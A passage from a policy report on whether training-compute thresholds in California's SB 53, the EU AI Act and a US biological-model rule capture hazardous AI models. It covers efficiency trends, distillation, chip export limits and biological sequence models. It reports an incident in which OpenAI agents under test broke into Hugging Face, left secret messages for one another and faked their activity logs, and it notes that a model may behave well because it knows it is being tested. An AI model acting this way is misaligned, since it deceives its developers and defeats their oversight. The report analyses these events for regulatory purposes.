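- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

The break-in caused no known injury and fell far below the catastrophic level, so none of these applied. Even a complete loss of control is not enough on its own.

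The fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident may meet some of these conditions but that it is far from clear it meets them all.

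On deception, they wrote in July that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task, and that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had let in to investigate, published more evidence. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log looks much more like deceiving the developer than taking a shortcut does. Snow testified before this evidence was published.

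Accounts differ on the exception for evaluations. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED also describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the fourth category. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability on a set task, not to see whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real company. The law's wording favours their reading, because it exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception.

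Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, on catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, and a break-in at one company falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and an incident with both features seems like good evidence that such a risk has grown. However, the law also requires a *material* increase in the chance of catastrophic harm, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether this incident showed one.

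### Whether the compute line also kept it out

The reporting duty applies only if a developer's model is above 10^26 FLOP and the incident fits one of the four categories. On the state's reading, the Hugging Face incident fit none of them, so the duty did not apply. The official accounts and the legal analysis are compatible on this point, but only the legal analysis gives detailed reasons.

| Source | On the incident | On the 10^26 line |
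|---|---|---|
| Snow's testimony, 10 August | It "did not meet the threshold" for reporting | He did not say that the models fell below it |
| Office of Emergency Services, statement to Mission Local | SB 53 does not make every cybersecurity incident reportable | Not mentioned |
| Arnold and Llerena, July | Three categories do not apply, and the fourth is doubtful | Not mentioned; they treat both models as frontier models |
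| State report of November, as the governor's office presents it | California should expand incident reporting | No change among the main recommendations |

It is harder to establish whether the models also met the first condition, because none of these accounts gives their training compute. Epoch AI identified a model above 10^26 as early as February 2025, and OpenAI is among the companies that spend most on training, so its best models of mid-2026 were probably above the line too. This is an inference from budgets, and a developer could reach the same abilities with less compute, so only OpenAI's records would settle the matter.

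At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's "thresholds" when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, Epoch AI's count contradicts her, since it placed Grok 3 above 10^26 seven months before Newsom signed the bill. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of threat that requires an incident report. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. That concern is fair, because developers calculate their own compute and decide for themselves whether an incident must be reported.

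SB 1047 had the same compute line but defined an incident differently. It would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a covered model acted autonomously in a way that no user had asked for, or a developer's controls failed critically, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition did not require deception. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, and officials could have argued over the increase in risk under that bill as well. But if he is right, the two bills would have treated the same models differently even though both used the 10^26 line.

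The Hugging Face incident is therefore poor evidence that the line is in the wrong place. If the models were above it, the line correctly picked out hazardous models before release, but the law required too little of their developer. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or an episode in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

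If the incident had been worse, training compute would have affected whether SB 53 required a report. Suppose each model had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the break-in had shut down a hospital and killed patients. The harm would fit the law's category for loss of control, but the law would not require a report because neither model would be a frontier model.

### What a report would have told the state

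Even when an incident is reportable, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They also point out that a developer has to know whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has increased, before it knows whether to report. Answering those questions often takes the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to start.

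OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the public learned of the break-in. A duty to report early signs might have given the state time to ask about the test environment. The outside investigators worked on OpenAI's terms, examining only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreeing not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective.

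Arnold and Llerena would have companies report the information most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risk. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures would all qualify, even if no one had been hurt. The two also want more information about models that companies use internally, and they would let regulators refine the rules over time. They suggest periodic reports for all but the most urgent events, to limit the burden of reporting. Because these triggers depend on what a model does, they would catch more events involving models above the compute line, but they would not help with models below it unless lawmakers also changed who has to report.

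### The response in California

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. By late August it was asking the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September Newsom signed bills to certify independent organisations that review AI models and to regulate AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites these bills among its reasons for further action. The order led to a new state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency published on 18 November.

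On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under an existing state law, the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. No court has ruled yet. The law applies to a business's conduct regardless of model size, so Bonta does not need to prove how much compute OpenAI used. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, whereas a compute threshold can impose duties before a model is finished.

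The state report would go much further than SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards to replace the ones companies write for themselves, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. It would expand incident reporting and require companies to prepare ways of shutting down their models. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

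The governor's office says the baseline standards should bind "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would remove the size trigger for that part of the law and answer Newsom's old objection about small models. Requiring every company to pay for independent testing at each stage would also be very expensive, so lawmakers will probably need some way to decide which models get full testing. In the same announcement, the governor's office refers to independent oversight for "powerful" models, which suggests a narrower group that a bill would have to define.

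Expanding incident reporting would make that definition more important. The present law's narrow categories exclude most incidents regardless of the model's size. If lawmakers widen the categories and leave the line at 10^26, training compute will more often decide whether an incident must be reported. A break-in by a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would be reportable, but an identical one by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would not. Singer and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one California still has to get right as it implements SB 53.

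The recommendations have no legal force yet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with the Legislature to implement them from January 2027. The Department of Technology's first review of the 10^26 definition is due at the start of that month, so lawmakers could revise the compute line and the incident categories in one bill.

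## Capable models trained below the legal lines

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a post that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said that some of them took far less and that some advanced the frontier of capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, AI companies usually keep such totals secret from competitors. If McCandlish is right, California's line has missed some of the most capable models.

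He gave no total for any model and did not say which ones fell below the line. His post also did not explain how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training, the work developers do on a model after its long first run on general data. It remains unclear whether the figure also includes synthetic data or the compute of any larger model used as a teacher. In a reply, the user Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus took less. If even one Claude model exceeds the line, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but California does not require a transparency report for the models below it.

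Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the line to 10^25, so McCandlish had an interest in disclosing figures that support that proposal. He said the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That expected burden makes the disclosure more credible, although the claim of greater efficiency also promotes the company.

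IT之家 also reports a claim that relying on the 10^26 line had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The evidence for this is weak, because the state's testimony and the published legal analysis both concerned the kind of incident, and McCandlish acknowledges that he cannot see other developers' training data. But he also disclosed that most of Anthropic's models were below the line, even though Anthropic spends heavily on training. This undermines the opposite inference, that OpenAI's models were probably above the line because OpenAI spends so much.

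### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already come close to the frontier with much less compute. Its technical report on V3, a language model released in December 2024, lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual estimate of training compute, six FLOP per active parameter per training token, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European line and a thirtieth of California's.

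A month later DeepSeek released R1, a V3-based "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. The extra training raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 10% to 71% and took about a fifth as much compute as V3's first run. If R1's extra training took a similar amount, the total including V3's training was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below 10^25.

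DeepSeek's R1 seemed to catch up within months with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, while using less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DeepSeek also posted R1's weights for anyone to download. When R1 appeared, it at least came close to meeting the European definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a score in a mathematics contest cannot show whether R1 was hazardous in absolute terms.

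### More compute, more capability

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on four main premises: more compute produces more capability; more capability brings more hazard; developers know a model's training compute early, and others can verify it; and a developer that stays below the threshold gives up capability. Their paper is partly a reply to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who criticised such thresholds in 2024.

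Controlled experiments support the link between compute and capability. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) increased training compute while keeping the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. The logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests followed a simple power law. A developer that changes only the amount of compute can therefore predict fairly well how accurate its model will be on such tests.

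A legal threshold has a harder job, because it compares models from developers who use different methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

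ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures methods that the whole field shares, the developer effect captures what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, all else equal.

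Models vary widely around that trend. After accounting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On the fitted trend, that difference corresponds to 1.27 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 78%. This is more than the effect of a tenfold change in compute, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the spread in efficiency was 186-fold.

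In the same study, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among models from ten major developers. Supporters of compute thresholds could cite its finding that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues got that figure by breaking down the score of the best model in a given period, so it helps explain why the leading models are good but does not show how well compute ranks the rest. They also estimated compute with the 6ND formula, which omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, so part of the apparent difference in efficiency may be compute they did not count.

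A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, finds a similar pattern with a different measure, the length of task a model can complete. Models trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about five times as long, but the post cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Qwen2 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but can complete much longer tasks.

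Newer evidence concerns loss, the error in a model's predictions, which sits between compute and capability in the defenders' argument. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss of Anthropic's models after pre-training, in reply to similar figures from OpenAI. He is Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

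| Model | Loss after pre-training | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index combines many tests into one number. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 score higher on the index because OpenAI gave them reasoning training that the loss figure does not reflect. Kaplan points out that a limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three generations of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

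Ranking models by compute can produce the same kind of error. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is an outsider's view of OpenAI's thinking, so it is weaker evidence than the test scores.

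According to Ansari's summary, Hooker objects that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that the relationship may weaken but expect this to happen gradually.

The trend that Mertens and colleagues found implies that if one model scores 10%, a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute would score about 72%. Few differences in method could cancel out a gap that large, so a compute threshold works well for excluding the thousands of small models that hobbyists and universities train. But among models within a factor of ten or so of the threshold, method matters at least as much as compute, and those are the models for which a regulator most needs the threshold to be right.

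### More capability, more hazard

A more capable model can help a malicious user do more damage, and people will rely on it for more important work. Heim and Koessler base their second premise on these two points, but they note that greater capability also makes some failures rarer. For example, a model that makes fewer mistakes is safer in a hospital. They say there is too little data to tell which effect is larger.

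Kaplan has since published results from Anthropic's automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same post-training process. Anthropic scored each model for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended. 机器之心 reports that the score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Lower is better, so the more capable models behaved better. Kaplan considers the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Even if the pattern is real, it mainly concerns how likely a model is to misbehave on its own. The harm people could do by misusing a model would still grow with its capability.

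Hooker's point that risk depends on how people use a model applies to any measure taken before release. A more serious problem for defenders of the thresholds is that hazards are specific, while compute is at best a guide to general ability. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set the record in mathematics. But on software engineering, which is closer to hacking, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. The gaps are small, but the order depends on the skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on how to build such general scores, acknowledges that a single number cannot really capture a model's capabilities.

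Hacking ability is also hard to compare with training compute because the same model can score differently depending on how much computation the tester allows. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes stricter safeguards for any model that can sometimes complete every step of TLO, a test of offensive cyber skills. It fixes the token budget at 100 million, because a test with no fixed budget misses models that would succeed with more tokens. Developers also usually keep training compute secret, so outsiders cannot plot hacking scores against it for the models that matter most.

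For biology, the closest general measure is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4o scored 48% on it and o1, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 77%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and the extra reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. On the trend that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, 10% more compute would raise a score of 48% by less than one percentage point, so a compute count would reflect almost none of the 29-point gain. However, answering science questions well is much easier than helping someone make a pathogen.

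### Known early and open to checks

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and Heim and Koessler add that companies that rent out chips could check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Hooker objects that a number fixed at the end of training doesn't account for what people do with the model afterwards. This is true, but the number is just as useful as an early warning.

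Changes in training methods are a bigger threat to this premise. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning normally added little to the total. But R1-Zero's later training took about 20% as much compute as its pre-training. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and reasoning training could soon account for most of the total. The European and Californian rules both count later training, which now looks like the better choice. However, a developer can extend reinforcement learning for as long as the results keep improving, so the total may be harder to forecast before training starts.

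Outsiders have also found it difficult to estimate compute without the developer's help. Before McCandlish's statement, Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks several of them took less than 10^26, and has revised his estimates of their size and of how Anthropic trained them. If his new guess is right, a well-informed observer was wrong by a factor of three or more. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in March 2025, when it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". Mollick added this to an article, and Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the note on his blog. In both cases the public learned where the models stood relative to 10^26 FLOP only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

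### Staying below the line costs capability

If methods stay the same, a developer that cuts its compute gets a weaker model. Hooker in effect replies that methods change, so a hard-coded threshold soon becomes obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that more efficient algorithms are ordinary progress, not an attempt to get around the rule.

That distinction matters when judging a developer's motives, but it does not help a regulator catch hazardous models, since a model that falls below the line because of honest progress is as dangerous as one kept there on purpose. The premise is sound for one developer deciding the size of its next model this month, but much weaker over several years, or when developers can get capability from something other than their own training runs. By 2026 they had three important ways to do so: more efficient algorithms and data, learning from a stronger model, and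 using more computation when the model answers.

### Better algorithms and data

Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and the small gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on a general knowledge test. Mertens and colleagues find that the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied.

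Researchers disagree about where these gains come from. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text written by other models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, on which modern language models are based. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

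The disagreement affects who can train a capable model below a compute threshold. If the gains depend on scale, a small developer with 10^23 FLOP benefits much less than a large company. If they come from data, anyone who obtains the data can benefit. The experiments on scale stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23, so these experiments are weak evidence about models near the legal lines.

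### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Companies now distil models routinely, because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller versions of Llama 4. A related method is to train on synthetic data. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training.

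Distillation helps a small model approach the ability of its teacher, but Epoch AI points out that it does not let a developer go beyond what its largest models can already do. A hazardous distilled model will therefore usually have a larger teacher that may be above the legal line, and testing the teacher can give regulators some warning about the student. But regulators will not get that warning if they do not know the student exists, and the two models may belong to different companies in different countries.

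### Computation at the time of answering

A trained model can do better if it reasons for longer, makes several attempts at a problem or works with tools. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a model that answers at once needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach some capability, while one that reasons at length or samples many answers might need only 10^24. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites TitanCA as a real example from cyber security. This system of cooperating AI agents found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Much of a system's ability can come from how its builders organise the agents, which does not affect the training compute of the underlying model.

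Users have to pay for the computation each time they use this kind of capability. A model that needs a great deal of computation to break into a network is more dangerous in the hands of a government than of a teenager, at least until the price falls. A training threshold cannot reflect this difference in hazard, because a model's training compute is the same whatever the user's budget.

Kaplan concludes that a model's total training compute is now a much worse guide to its capability than its loss is, though he also has doubts about loss. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research. It would still need a great deal of compute, perhaps its most important resource, for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had expected the biggest spenders to keep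 producing the most capable models. The two views are compatible if spending means a company's total compute rather than the size of one training run, but the European and Californian thresholds apply to the compute used for a particular model.

### How fast the line drifts

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that after t years a developer needs 10^26 / 3^t FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26. The requirement reaches 10^25 when 3^t = 10:

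t = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

After a little over two years, a model as capable as the least capable ones above California's line would fall below the European one.

The newest published estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is somewhat slower. It combines four earlier estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.92). At that rate the tenfold drop takes 2.5 years, but the range is 0.42 to 2.02 log points, so it could take 1.1 to 5.5 years. Tadepalli gives priority to the efficiency of running models, which suits his question about automated research better than it suits a law based on training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year.

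Other estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ far more widely. At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the prices of open models. Epoch AI guesses tenfold for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold from the smallest models to reach each level of capability.

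The last column below applies each rate to the 37 months since October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | FLOP needed in December 2026 to match a 10^26 model of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4.9 years | 2 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 6 × 10^24 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 2.1 years | 3 × 10^24 |
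| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year | 8 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months | 3 × 10^20 |

The bottom row cannot be right over three years. An A100 chip at full speed performs 3 × 10^20 operations in less than two weeks, and nobody can use one chip for two weeks to train a model that matches what 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2023. The tenfold rate also looks doubtful over long periods, as Epoch AI recognises. It would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. High rates may describe how quickly others catch up with a new frontier model, with help from its outputs, but they may not last for years. Gundlach's rate is probably too low for this purpose because it excludes gains from better data, which a regulator should also care about.

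The two middle rates seem the most reasonable for a period of several years. At those rates, by December 2026 a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from October 2023 with less compute than the European threshold. California's threshold is fixed at 10^26 FLOP, but a model trained with that much compute today would be about as capable as one that would have taken 17 to 30 times as much (1.7 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP) when the number first appeared in American policy.

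### Whether developers kept models small to avoid a rule

The known cases have simpler explanations than developers trying to stay below the thresholds. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 before the European duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order that set the 10^26 threshold and before California adopted SB 53.

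The Claude models of 2026 are a better test of whether developers stay below the threshold to avoid regulation, since SB 53 was in force when Anthropic released them. But Anthropic had supported the law and then asked for a threshold ten times lower, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. McCandlish's remark that many of the models took far less than 10^26 operations to train is also evidence against avoidance, because a developer that wanted the most capable model it could build below the threshold would stop just short of it.

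To check whether developers trim training runs to stay under a threshold, statisticians would normally look for models bunched just below it. This requires training compute totals for many models on both sides. Regulators collect these totals mainly from developers that have crossed the threshold or expect to, so they have little data on the models just below it. Until developers disclose those totals, nobody can rule out that some have trimmed a run to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

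### Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fit a technical limit in US export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified its newer H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

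The H800's slower connections made it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, but engineers could work around much of this difficulty. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on connection speed and adopted a measure called total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The A800 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the new limit of 4,800. The H800 also exceeded the limit.

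Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400 that applied to chips of its type. This time the company had to give up more than half of the A800's processing power to comply. The H20 also had fast memory, which is useful for running finished models but did not count towards the new measure. In April 2025 the US government extended the licence requirement to the H20.

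## Biological models and the separate 10^23 line

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought the 10^26 threshold into American policy. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which records the order of the chemical units that make up DNA, RNA and proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

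### What the order required

A company developing a model above either line had to tell the federal government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the weights and the training process. It also had to report results from red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model (Federal Register, 2023). Until the government published guidance on such tests, the company had to include the results of any it had run on whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop or use. These provisions required only disclosure and did not stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

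Both lines were placeholders until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The order gives no reason for choosing 10^23. The most likely explanation is that biological models were much smaller than language models, so a line of 10^26 would have missed all of them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written soon after the order, found one biological model above 10^23 and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of that line. The order also commissioned a National Academies study of how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks, so the government chose the number before it had that assessment.

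Nothing equivalent followed the revocation. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 American policies and found none with an enforceable duty that begins when a model produces a protein design. Existing controls start later, for example when someone orders synthetic DNA. The paper came out of a short hackathon and had no independent legal review, but the federal measures adopted since the revocation are consistent with its finding, because they concern laboratory research. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a May 2025 order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. A July 2026 policy prohibited federal support for defined kinds of this research. Whether the prohibition applies depends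 on the experiment, regardless of the size of any model the scientists use.

### What the models do and how large they are

Sequence models learn patterns in biological data much as language models learn patterns in text. Some predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, and some propose new proteins for a particular job, such as binding to a drug target. Others estimate the effect of a mutation or find the stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. Researchers use these models to develop vaccines and medicines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more harmful. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and researchers had confirmed that it worked. But researchers had used the Evo family of DNA models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of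 those viruses were viable.

The largest model in Epoch AI's early analysis was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Counting each base pair as one token, the usual formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

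The protein model ESM3 also exceeds the biological line, according to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | More than 10^23 | Above | Below | Below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times | 6% | 0.6% |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times | 22% | 2.2% |

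Newer models have not changed this picture much. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from April 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Where researchers could estimate training compute, it ranged from 10^17 FLOP, which a single A100 chip at full speed performs in about five minutes, to 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs specific to biology were about a hundredth the size of frontier training runs.

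Most of the models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much data as Evo 2 used. Most of the field therefore falls below the 10^23 line, even though that line is a thousand times lower than the general one.

### How definitions decide what the number covers

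The order's lower line applied only to a model that used "primarily biological sequence data", and Epoch AI pointed out that a developer could avoid it by mixing in other data. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically sees about ten trillion tokens. Suppose its developer includes all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases, at an assumed 300 tokens each. These would total about 2 trillion tokens, a fifth of the data. The developer would have used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP on protein sequences, twenty times the biological line, but would not have had to report, because four-fifths of the data was something else.

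The same word likely excludes one of the three models that Halstead lists as exceeding 10^23. Epoch AI thinks Galactica, a language model trained partly on biological databases, probably fell outside the rule because most of its data was text. Another of the three, xTrimoPGLM-100B, came from China, where an American reporting duty would have been hard to enforce.

The order also placed its duty to report models on "companies", while its duty to report large computing clusters named individuals and other organisations as well. Epoch AI finds that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, although companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. Read literally, the order would have exempted many developers of these models from reporting them.

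The European and Californian rules cover only general-purpose and foundation models, so a model that only designed proteins would fall outside both even if it took 10^27 FLOP to train. Evo 2 took more than the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses as a separate indicator of a general-purpose model, but the indicator also requires a model to generate language, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA sequences. Halstead adds that the Act's rules for high-risk uses depend on what a developer intends a system for, and developers do not intend their biological tools for making weapons.

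Halstead does expect the Act to cover future models that combine language with advanced biological abilities, which matters because the hazard may come from the combination. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, warns that connecting a biological tool to a general-purpose model for planning could make misuse easier. The general-purpose model might help with the science as well as the software. Chan and colleagues report that a leading language model scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with 22.1% for virologists working in their own specialities. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Neither the biological tool's training compute nor the general-purpose model's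 would show what a user could do with the two together.

### An index that rated tools by what they can do

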